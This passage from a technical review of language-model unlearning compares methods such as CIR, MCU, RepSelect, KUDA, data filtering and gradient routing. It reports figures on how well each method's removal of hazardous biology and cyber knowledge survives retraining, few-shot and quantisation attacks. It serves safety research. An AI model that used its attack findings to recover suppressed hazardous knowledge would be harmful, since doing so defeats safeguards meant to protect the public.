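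Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B support the general pattern. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and an attack often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with NPO, RMU and MLP breaking.

Adding CIR made MLP breaking far more robust, yet most of the resulting change in the model's representations still lay in the dominant components. CIR filters the activations entering an MLP and the gradients at its output, but neither filter prevents the output itself from moving along a dominant direction. So avoiding dominant directions in the representations cannot be the whole reason CIR's removals last.

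### How much of an attack reaches the edit

Sondej and colleagues ask how much of an attack falls in the directions that unlearning changed. Their proposition considers an idealised edit that avoids the top $k$ input directions of $G$ completely. It also assumes that the attacker's total update is a multiple of $G$. The share of the attack, by squared size, that falls in the edited directions is then

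$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 1, and the edit avoids the top two directions, the share is $2/127$, or 1.6 per cent.

This is correct under its assumptions, but it does not limit how much knowledge an attacker can recover. A share of 1.6 per cent by squared length is about an eighth by length. An attack that moved the weights eight times as far as the edit did would therefore move them about as far as the edit did within the edited directions. Whether this undid the edit would depend on the direction of that movement.

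Even an attack with no overlap could succeed. If a developer lowers the second weight in the two-input example by 10, an attacker can restore the hazardous output by raising the first weight by 1. This also raises the output on harmless text, but the attacker may not care. In a real network, a change along one shared direction shifts the output in much the same way for every text that uses that direction, so such a change could not easily restore hundreds of facts with different answers. This may be a better reason to expect edits to minor directions to last, but it is not part of the proposition.

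Real attacks are also less concentrated than the worked example. Sondej and colleagues simulated one on Llama-3.1-8B and examined the part of its update that lay within the first 400 principal components of the forget set's activations. By squared size, 34 per cent of that part fell in the top 50 components, compared with 12.5 per cent for an even spread. The figure was between 33 and 41 per cent for four older unlearning methods and about 6 per cent for RepSelect. The attack favoured the dominant directions, as the theory predicts, but about two-thirds of the measured part fell outside the top 50. Because RepSelect damps 512 directions and the measurement covers only 400, the measurement cannot show how much of the attack reached the directions that RepSelect edits at full strength.

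Research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, gives some indirect support. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that later training concentrates its changes in the dominant directions of a model's weight matrices. It also describes earlier work that limited the loss of old skills by keeping new training out of those directions. However, the dominant directions of the weights are not the same as those of the activations or gradients.

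Another experiment suggests that low overlap is not the main reason RepSelect's edits last. Sondej and colleagues designed an attack that removed the 512 strongest directions from its gradient and used only the rest. If the edits lasted only because ordinary attacks miss them, this attack should have worked better than ordinary retraining. It raised the probability of hazardous biology answers from 2.0 to 2.7 per cent, while ordinary retraining raised it to 3.8 per cent. Training on some facts seems to reveal little about how to change the weaker directions to restore others, which fits Xiao and colleagues' argument about signal and noise better than it fits the overlap calculation.

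### Are the minor directions specific to the forget set?

Sondej and colleagues call the minor directions "forget-specific", but their measurements point the other way. They calculated the principal components of activations on hazardous-biology text, then measured how much of the variance each group of components explained on that text and on ordinary biology text from the web. These are the results for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with the last row worked out from the others:

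| Components | Share of forget-set variance (%) | Share of retain-set variance (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| All the rest | 35.1 | 72.2 | 0.5 |

The dominant directions are relatively more active on hazardous text. Ordinary biology text has about twice as large a share of its variance beyond the first 400 components as hazardous biology text does. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because principal components calculated from the forget set capture as much of that set's variance as possible. But a separate measurement on smaller models showed the same pattern. The difference between the average forget-set and retain-set activations was at least 20 times as closely aligned with the dominant components as with the minor ones. Retain-set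 text also activated the minor components more strongly than forget-set text did.

Minor directions could also be specific in the sense that they distinguish individual facts. A dominant direction may indicate that a text is about viruses, which separates the forget set from most other writing but does not separate one fact about viruses from another. Individual facts may depend on combinations of minor directions. If so, harmless facts depend on them too, and an edit there could erase a harmless fact about viruses without affecting average scores.

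Sondej and colleagues contrast broad dominant components with specialised minor ones, but this contrast is much less clear in Qwen3-8B. In that model, one of the sentences that most activated a minor component stated the elementary fact that a certain pathogen is a bacterium, while two of the dominant components responded to detailed molecular biology.

The table also shows that the first 400 components hold only 28 per cent of the variance of ordinary biology text, so most of its activity lies outside them. This weakens the theoretical reason for expecting little damage, which is that an edit that completely avoids the top directions has no effect on text whose activations lie entirely within them. RepSelect finds its directions from the gradient, but they show the same decline in the ratio, from 3.9 to 1.2. If its edits do little damage, this is probably because the remaining activity is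 spread over thousands of directions, so any one text overlaps little with the edit. It would be more accurate to describe the minor directions as little used by any one text than as forget-specific.

### Location and amount of damage

A more direct test of the theory is to confine the edit to chosen directions and then attack the edited model. Sondej and colleagues restricted unlearning to separate bands of the forget gradient's directions. Edits in the weaker bands generally produced more forgetting, and attacks reversed less of it. In one case, the removal of harmful replies about animals from Qwen3.5-9B, edits in the stronger bands produced more forgetting at first, but attacks reversed more of it. Xiao and colleagues compared MCU, which removes the dominant directions from the loss, with versions that removed the same number of middle or random directions. MCU had the lowest score after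 the attack. These experiments are better evidence than either theorem that the location of an edit affects how well it withstands attack.

An edit that does little general damage can still be easy to undo. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models whose internal structure had changed a lot on forget-set text but little on general text recovered easily. A relearning attack raised RMU's score by 27 percentage points. Models that had changed a lot on general text recovered little, but only because they had stopped working properly. RMU's effects are narrow here, but according to Xiao and colleagues it produces them through dominant directions. So "narrower" has to refer to the structure that an edit uses, and low damage on a general test does not show that this structure is narrow.

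*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the strongest singular directions of the gradient and discarding the weakest, which looks like the opposite of RepSelect. But it decomposes the sum of the forget and retain gradients. If the forget gradient along some direction is 5 and the retain gradient is −4.9, the sum is only 0.1. A weak direction in this method is therefore often one where forgetting and retaining conflict, whereas in RepSelect it is one that the forget set uses little. Both recommendations could improve selectivity. The paper's image-classification tests measure accuracy and privacy, not recovery after retraining, so they provide no evidence about robustness.

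RepSelect's results also contradict the 0.1 per cent rule as a general law. When Sondej and colleagues raised the disruption budget from 0.003 to 0.3 in KL divergence, the probability of hazardous biology answers after an attack fell from 7.7 to 0.5 per cent. RepSelect's MMLU score stayed between 68.7 and 70.4 per cent for budgets up to 0.03, compared with 71.3 per cent for the original model, but dropped to 49.4 per cent at 0.3. Loss must have risen by far more than 0.1 per cent at that budget, yet the extra forgetting survived the attack. Disruption therefore does not always make forgetting fragile, although at the loosest budgets RepSelect gained robustness only by giving up general ability.

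## How well do narrower edits hold up in experiments?

Edits that avoid widely shared directions have survived retraining much better than edits made with older methods, and they have done little general damage at low strength. Most of the evidence comes from the papers that introduced CIR, MCU and RepSelect, whose experiments used small sets of facts and models of no more than 16 billion parameters.

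### CIR and a retest by another group

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, using 144 biology and 203 cyber questions from WMDP that had short answers and that the model could already answer better than chance. They developed the method on a fifth of these questions and reported results on the rest. The forget set consisted of three plain sentences per question, written by a language model to state the fact. The attack then made 100 passes over four-fifths of the facts. The remaining fifth, kept for testing, covers only about 22 biology and 33 cyber questions, so each question accounts for three to five percentage points.

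Training with CIR stopped once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent, while the older methods were allowed to reach 3 per cent. CIR still reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best older method, Circuit Breakers, on biology, and 30 times as much on cyber. These ratios make CIR's effect look larger than it was, because the older methods barely lowered accuracy. For example, a method that lowers a score by 10 points has 30 times the effect of one that lowers it by a third of a point.

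In a smaller comparison, with a budget of 0.5 per cent and no training on a retain set, the Circuit Breakers loss left accuracy on the cyber questions at 57.2 per cent after the attack. Accuracy fell to 43.7 per cent when CIR filtered the updates, and to 37.4 per cent when the researchers also switched to the MLP-breaking loss. The filtering accounted for about two-thirds of the total drop.

Xiao and colleagues, who had no part in developing CIR, retested it on the same question sets while working on MCU. With the MLP-breaking loss, accuracy after the attack was 29.7 per cent on biology, compared with 64.0 for the original model, and 37.2 on cyber, compared with 57.6. On a new set of facts, the dates of twentieth-century events, accuracy fell from 68.4 to 39.4. They therefore reproduced the main result, though mostly on the same material.

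Some of the accuracy that the attack still recovered on the cyber questions may not reflect knowledge. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the questions where the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14 per cent of the other questions. A model can do well on such questions by choosing the most detailed answer.

### What MCU adds

The figures below, from Xiao and colleagues, are for the cyber questions on Llama-3.1-8B. Every edited model uses the MLP-breaking loss.

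| Model | MMLU (%) | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| MLP breaking alone | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| With CIR and a sharpness term | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |

MCU without CIR had little effect on robustness and did not preserve general ability. When Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU, the MMLU score fell from 52.8 to 49.3 per cent. CIR kept MMLU close to its original level, which suggests that filtering the weight updates improves selectivity more than changing what the loss measures. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the researchers ran each method until it had removed enough knowledge. By then, loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 13 per cent with MLP breaking alone, compared with 0.1 per cent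 with CIR.

Adding MCU to CIR cut the gap between pre-attack and post-attack scores from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that improvement arose because the model with MCU had forgotten less before the attack. When Xiao and colleagues compared versions that had forgotten equally, adding MCU lowered post-attack accuracy from 38.9 to 32.6 per cent on cyber and from 29.6 to 25.4 per cent on biology. MCU therefore adds some robustness, but less than the change in the gap suggests.

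In the last row of the table, the sharpness term, which trains the model to withstand small changes to its weights, gave a better result with CIR than MCU did. The paper reports this only in an appendix. MCU was ahead by 5.0 points on biology and 6.0 on dates. Each WMDP test has perhaps 30 to 40 questions, so differences of this size are weak evidence for ranking the two.

Leaving the mean direction in MCU's loss raised post-attack accuracy on biology from 26.4 to 35.4 per cent, which is worse than CIR alone. Adding MCU to CIR also helped on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, lowering post-attack accuracy on the WMDP questions by 5 to 9 points.

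Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at MCU's mechanism, training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activations. The attack raised the combined method's accuracy to 28.7 per cent on cyber and 28.0 per cent on biology. Someone who has the original model has no reason to repair the unlearned one, so this is a stress test rather than a realistic threat. It was not clearly a harder test than ordinary retraining, since it recovered less accuracy on cyber and slightly more on biology.

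### RepSelect on three models and five datasets

RepSelect has had the broadest testing of the three. Sondej and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion for any one token. Three of their five datasets concern knowledge: hazardous biology, hazardous cyber knowledge, and facts about ten famous people from the RWKU benchmark. The other two concern tendencies to give harmful replies about animals and to flatter the user.

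The study compared RepSelect with five older methods, including GradDiff, NPO and RMU. Every method had the study's standard disruption budget of 0.01 and 30 attempts to find good settings. For each method, the study used the settings that best resisted the retraining attack, so the older methods had a fair chance to be robust. The score is the highest average per-token probability that the model gave to the correct or harmful answer during ten passes of retraining.

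RepSelect had the lowest post-attack score in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as the best older method's, with a median of 10. The method's ICML 2026 abstract, also by Sondej and colleagues, gives a range of 4 to 50 and adds a fourth model, Gemma-4-E4B.

After the attack, Llama's answer probability on hazardous biology was 16.8 per cent for the original model, 14.8 per cent with NPO and 3.8 per cent with RepSelect. NPO with a sharpness term did worse than plain NPO, at 15.6 per cent. In tests on biology and animal abuse, RepSelect lowered MMLU scores by at most half a percentage point on any of the three models.

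The results for tendencies are much weaker. On Llama, RepSelect reduced the probability of harmful replies about animals from 15.6 to 12.8 per cent, but retraining raised it to 17.8 per cent, higher than in the original model. The same retraining also makes the original model worse, and the probability with RepSelect was about 13 per cent lower than in the retrained original. Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions per token compound. Since $0.87^{50}$ is about 0.001, a 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely. But this applies to one exact wording, and someone who wants a harmful reply will accept many others.

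Answer probability is also an indirect measure, because the test supplies the correct answer one token at a time. To test what the model would write by itself, the researchers asked 95 biology questions and measured the share of words in the reference answer that appeared in its reply. After retraining, the share was 28.3 per cent for the original model, 25.2 per cent for NPO and 16.9 per cent for RepSelect. A model that had never learned the facts would still match some words, so RepSelect's score, though more than half the original model's, does not mean that more than half the knowledge survived. It is hard to say how much did without an oracle model for comparison.

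Damage to neighbouring knowledge, which MMLU can miss, is the least tested part of the claim. Sondej and colleagues had the unlearned model continue passages of ordinary biology from the web, and its continuations overlapped with the real text by 30.8 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent for the original model. The result is reassuring, but the test is undemanding, since a continuation can share many words with the real text and still get the biology wrong. RWKU includes 275 questions about the people whose facts the model should keep. These would be a better test, but the main comparison does not use them.

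The hazardous facts are also a narrow sample. The biology forget set has 189 questions, all with answers shorter than 60 characters, and none of them tests a skill. The experiments show that a model can durably lose isolated facts, but not that it would lose the ability to plan or troubleshoot a procedure. Sondej and Yang say that making a model safe in biology and cyber security would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. These tests don't show whether removing that many would fit within a budget that was enough for 189 questions.

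### Prompts, quantisation and attacks designed for RepSelect

Sondej and colleagues tried several other ways to recover hazardous biology from Llama. These are the answer probabilities, in per cent:

| Test | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Retraining on other hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Retraining on ordinary biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
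| Retraining on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Rounding weights to 8 bits | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |

The results for ordinary biology text matter most for the theory behind RepSelect. If the edit had damaged structure shared with harmless biology, retraining on that text should have repaired the damage and raised the probability noticeably, but it rose by only 0.1 points.

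In a few-shot attack, the user puts several hazardous questions and answers before the real question, without changing the model's weights. With five examples, NPO's answer probability on biology rose from 13.9 to 51.1 per cent, almost the same as the original model's 51.7. RepSelect's stayed at 0.1 per cent. On animal abuse the gap was much smaller, with 1.3 per cent for RepSelect and 2.0 for GradDiff. The researchers tuned a separate set of models for this test, so the results do not show that one edited model would resist both prompts and retraining equally well.

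In another test, the attacker had full knowledge of how RepSelect works. It estimated the strongest directions from its own data and damped them in its updates, so that its changes fell mainly where RepSelect had made its edit. For Llama on biology, this attack raised the answer probability from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, while ordinary retraining of the same model raised it to 3.3 per cent. The pattern was the same for animal abuse and for Qwen.

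This attack weakens the largest part of the attacker's gradient, and the attack described earlier discarded the 512 strongest directions altogether, so it is not very surprising that both did worse than ordinary retraining. These results rule out the simplest way of exploiting RepSelect's design, but a skilled attacker might find another. Sondej and colleagues designed both attacks on their own method, and they invite other researchers to try more.

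### What happens when the budget is looser

The best evidence about the tradeoff itself comes from an experiment in which Sondej and colleagues loosened RepSelect's disruption budget a hundredfold, from 0.003 to 0.3. They ran the five older methods at the same budgets, again removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama, and attacked every resulting model the same way.

At the tightest budget, RepSelect left a post-attack answer probability of 7.7 per cent, while none of the older methods got below 11.0 per cent at any budget. RepSelect was thus more robust than the older methods were at the loosest budget, while changing the model's predictions on Wikipedia text a hundredth as much. Up to a budget of 0.03, it lowered the model's MMLU score by only one to three points.

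Even with a better method, further robustness still reduced general ability. The MMLU score fell from the original 71.3 per cent to 61.4 at a budget of 0.1 and 49.4 at 0.3, the budget that brought the post-attack probability down to 0.5 per cent. Since guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, the most robust model had lost nearly half of the original's margin over guessing.

The older methods kept their MMLU scores between 68 and 72 per cent throughout, even at a budget of 0.3. At that budget, RepSelect lost about 22 points on MMLU and the older methods lost almost none, although they all disturbed predictions on Wikipedia text by about the same amount. Methods that disturb Wikipedia predictions equally are therefore not necessarily equally selective. This matters less at the standard budget of 0.01, where RepSelect's MMLU losses were small.

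The steep part of the curve may overstate how much MMLU a model must lose when knowledge is removed. There is no oracle for hazardous biology, so nobody knows what answer probability a model that had never learned these facts would have after the same retraining. If it were 3 per cent, pushing RepSelect's model down to 0.5 per cent would train it to avoid correct answers that an ignorant model would sometimes give, and the lost MMLU would result from overshooting. If it were close to zero, removing the knowledge completely would really lower MMLU that much.

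The curve also describes only one version of one method. Sondej and colleagues reused the settings that had worked best at a budget of 0.01, and other settings might do better at looser budgets. The version they now recommend, which is based on the retain set, might also do better. In a separate comparison on Qwen, using facts about famous people, that version lowered the post-attack probability to 23.8 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for equally strong damping based on the forget set. On the WMDP questions, the two were within 0.8 points of each other. The newer version may therefore improve the tradeoff further for some kinds of knowledge and hardly at all for others.

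### Other methods that restrict the edit

Several other methods choose where to edit based on what the model uses to process retained text. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pushes activations on forget-set text away from their original direction, but first removes from each update the directions that matter to the retain set. In principle, it could confine the edit to the null space, the directions in which retained text has no activity, and so leave the layer's output on that text unchanged.

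In practice, the forget set and the retain set overlap so much that this strict rule prevents the model from forgetting properly. KUDA therefore also allows directions where retained text has a little activity. If $u_i$ are the principal directions of the retained text's activations, without subtracting the mean, and $\lambda_i$ measures the activity along each, the filtered update is

$$\Delta W' = \Big(\sum_{i:\,\lambda_i<\tau} u_i u_i^{\top}\Big)\,\Delta W$$

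Here the rows of $\Delta W$ correspond to the layer's inputs. When Fang and colleagues lowered the threshold $\tau$, the model kept more general ability but forgot less.

On Zephyr-7B, KUDA and RMU performed almost equally well. KUDA cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.8 to 29.9 per cent and left MMLU at 57.1, one point below the original. RMU's figures were 29.2 and 56.9. The methods differed much more on Qwen3-8B, where MMLU fell from 73.0 per cent to 68.9 with KUDA and to 60.0 with RMU, even though KUDA also removed more of the targeted knowledge.

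Fang and colleagues then replaced Wikipedia as the retain set with harmless text close in subject to the forget set. When KUDA and RMU forgot about equally, KUDA scored 54.5 per cent on MMLU and RMU scored 51.9. Both scores were lower than with Wikipedia, so the closer retain set made it harder to remove some knowledge while keeping the rest, even for KUDA, which was designed to separate the two.

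KUDA's robustness tests used prompts that emphasise key words, quantisation, and an attempt to detect which texts the model had trained on. None of these retrains the model, so the results support KUDA's selectivity but don't show whether it resists relearning attacks. K-FADE, the method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, gives reason for caution because it did not withstand retraining on related documents. Sondej and colleagues group it with KUDA as a method that steers updates away from what retained text uses. They also cite Zhou and colleagues' geometric-disentanglement unlearning (2026) as a successful use of projected weight updates. Protecting the retain set is evidently not enough to make a removal last, though RepSelect's recommended version shows that directions taken from the retain set can be part of a robust method.

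Another approach deletes directions from the activations while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) inserts a trained matrix after selected layers of Llama-2-7B. Each matrix removes a few directions that are active on the forget set and perpendicular to the activations of retained examples. The researchers removed one school biology topic, then retrained the model for five passes on two neighbouring topics. Accuracy on the removed topic was then 38.3 per cent, compared with at least 50.6 per cent for the older methods.

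They describe the projection as irreversible because no later layer can reconstruct a direction that the matrix has deleted, but this is true only while the matrix stays in place. The method trains about 100,000 new parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, so if a developer released the model in this form, a user could remove the inserted matrices and recover the original model.

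## Does keeping knowledge separate during training avoid the tradeoff?

The methods described so far start with a network that has already learned the unwanted material. A developer who controls the original training can instead leave that material out, which produces an oracle model. An oracle has no suppressed knowledge for an attacker to recover, and it needs no edits after training that could damage structure harmless text also uses. This makes it the strongest candidate for removal that is both narrow and robust.

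The developer still has to decide which text to leave out. A review article on viruses may teach a model ordinary medicine as well as something hazardous, and leaving it out to avoid the hazard also loses the medical knowledge. The developer may therefore face the tradeoff when choosing training data rather than when removing knowledge from a trained network.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about hazardous biology. Both of their filters start with a list of key terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. The stricter filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter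 final phase. The milder filter differed only in the final phase, where a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed about half of them. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training.

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the WMDP biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped any question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, in which they compared the probability the model gave to each answer without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored no better than guessing on this version.

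The filters had only minor effects on general ability, which the researchers tested with high-school and college biology questions, among others. But they left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap so much with the hazardous topics. The tests therefore didn't measure the most closely related knowledge, and the filters may well have reduced it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's precision at 44 per cent, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

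The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid Circuit Breakers, had no effect on the filtered models.

Filtering did not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker also retrained the model. Someone who already has the passage can read it, so this weakness matters less when the answer is easy to look up than when the model can search for material and combine it in ways the user could not.

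### What it costs to teach the missing subject

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a retraining run of 305 million tokens, the amount resisted, would cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation is cheap but expect the data to be the larger obstacle. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

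Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size, but performance on other proteins hardly changed. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it about the same for other proteins.

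This removal is very selective, yet retraining on the missing virus families restored the lost performance for at most about $80. The oracle standard measures whether an attacker has a head start, not whether the subject is expensive to learn. A removal can fully meet that standard and still give little protection against someone who has the right data.

### Cutting more finely

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of harmless text to catch a few unwanted passages, and it may miss short passages in documents that look harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents, so they filter individual tokens instead. Their classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. The developer then skips those tokens when updating the weights, and can also replace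 them with a blank marker. An article about farming that mentions foodborne illness can lose only its medical phrases.

Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medicine but keep biology. They varied the filter to remove between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents. With token replacement, the largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Even with token filtering, scores on biology questions fell slightly, but scores on more distant subjects did not fall noticeably.

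Token replacement, the finer filter, was also more robust than document filtering. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical performance after token replacement as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU. Document filtering's advantage was therefore much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford measured how well the model predicts medical papers. That score can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style, before it learns many facts.

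Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use the same measure in *DETER* and find that filtering alone gives very little protection. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20 per cent of the training tokens, but a filtered model with 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one. As a second defence, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows their results for the largest model. The loss on biology questions is relative to an unfiltered model, so a higher figure means more damage to neighbouring knowledge.

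| Method | Added loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to restore medical performance (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 0.59 | 2.09 |

Gradient ascent during training beat both RMU and token filtering on selectivity and robustness together. It made relearning about 20 times as slow as document filtering alone did, with modestly more damage to biology knowledge. From the smallest model (113 million parameters) to the largest, the number of tokens needed for relearning rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million, and the added loss on biology questions fell from 1.01 to 0.59. The trend is encouraging, but Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression on the largest model, which probably explains some of the lower damage.

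It is less clear why the suppressed models relearn so slowly. The filtered model still learned some medicine from the remaining text, and gradient ascent may have removed part of that knowledge. Gradient ascent may also have made medicine harder for the network to learn, which would be a different kind of protection than lacking the knowledge. After a longer attack, the suppressed model did about as well on medical questions as the model with token filtering.

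All these comparisons use RMU or Circuit Breakers as the method for removing knowledge after training, so they do not show that filtering would also be more robust than CIR or RepSelect.

### Training knowledge into a part that can be deleted

A developer can also train on all the data and control where in the network the unwanted knowledge goes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea. In its version for language models, the developer adds spare neurons to some layers before training. On selected tokens from the forget set, the original neurons in those layers learn more slowly or not at all, so the spare neurons do most of the learning. The developer then deletes the spare neurons and briefly trains the remaining network on retained text to repair any damage.

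Routing has an advantage over simply filtering out the text that a developer has labelled as unwanted, because the reserved part of the model also picks up related knowledge that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In one experiment, they let the word "California" update only the weights feeding a single number in the model's activations. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had placed no restriction on those words.

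Selective gradient masking (SGTM), by Shilov and colleagues, is a refined version of routing, and Wybitul and colleagues used it to vary entanglement. It reserves a small part of every layer for the forget set. In a model with 254 million parameters, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads (which carry information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

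| Text | Reserved part while the model reads it | Weights that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget set | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as retain set | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

For forget-set text, the procedure calculates the gradient for the whole network as usual, then sets it to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. For labelled retain-set text, it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network has to learn to work without it. Once training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero:

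$$\theta_{\text{reserved}} \leftarrow 0$$

Cloud and colleagues' version instead blocks gradients at the activations. This also distorts the updates to earlier layers and lets some forget-set text change weights that remain after deletion. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two versions on Wikipedia, the older one performed about as well at the end of training as a model trained with simple filtering did a fifth of the way through.

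Knowledge from unlabelled text probably also ends up in the reserved units, because a weight's update is proportional to its input. Once labelled biology articles have trained these units to respond to biology, an unlabelled biology article activates them strongly and so changes their outgoing weights more. The units also contribute to the correct prediction, which reduces the error and therefore the updates to the other weights.

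Shilov and colleagues found part of this pattern when they measured the size of the updates. Forget-set text changed the reserved weights much more than other text did, even with all masking turned off. But both kinds of text changed the remaining weights by similar amounts, so update size alone cannot explain why so little forget-set knowledge ends up in those weights.

### SGTM against filtering on Wikipedia

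Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared it with a weak filter, which leaves out articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also leaves out medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less compute an ordinary model would need to perform as badly. A figure of 38 per cent, for example, means an ordinary model would reach the same level with 62 per cent of the compute.

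| Method | Cost to medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | Cost to general knowledge (%) | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7 | −10 | 325 |
| SGTM | 38 | 5 | 350 |
| Strict filter | 67 | −15 | 350 |

SGTM made learning biology 99 per cent less efficient, compared with 95 or 96 per cent for the filters. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the saved compute was used to train them on more text about other subjects. SGTM made learning general knowledge slightly less efficient, by a figure the paper gives as 5 per cent in one place and 6 per cent in another.

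All three methods were far more robust than RMU, which took only 50 steps to reverse. Restoring biology knowledge after SGTM was close to teaching the subject again, because it took about 92 million tokens of biology text, two-thirds of all the biology in the training data.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers the best tradeoff, because it left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did when performance on other subjects was equal. That comparison uses models from different points in training. A developer choosing between the finished models might well prefer the weak filter, which did much less damage to neighbouring subjects and whose model took almost as long to relearn biology. When the researchers started the relearning attack from filtered models that matched SGTM's general ability, the SGTM and weakly filtered models needed about the same number of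 steps to relearn it.

The weak filter's 7 per cent penalty arose even though nobody edited the network and the filter kept the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model was worse at those subjects because biology articles help to teach them. Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to have a larger penalty, since it would also remove the biology in articles with other labels. Even a perfect filter would therefore weaken a model's knowledge of closely related subjects.

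### When the labels are wrong

SGTM has a clearer advantage over filtering when some of the forget set goes unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove their knowledge of Spanish. The models' Spanish improved quickly once even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter, but much more slowly with SGTM.

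They measured leakage as the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to match the model after deletion, divided by the amount of Spanish text left unlabelled. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7 per cent. With filtering, it would be 100 per cent by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these are tiny networks, and a language is much easier to separate than a branch of biology.

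SGTM needs more compute than filtering for the same performance on retained text, and it removed no more Spanish than a filter that caught every Spanish story, so its value depends on how many unwanted documents the labels miss. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became much less effective when they raised their classifier's error rate even slightly by flipping labels at random. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively. Larger models recover much of the lost harmless knowledge from the text that remains, but more aggressive filters still lowered performance on everything.

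### Larger models and separate modules

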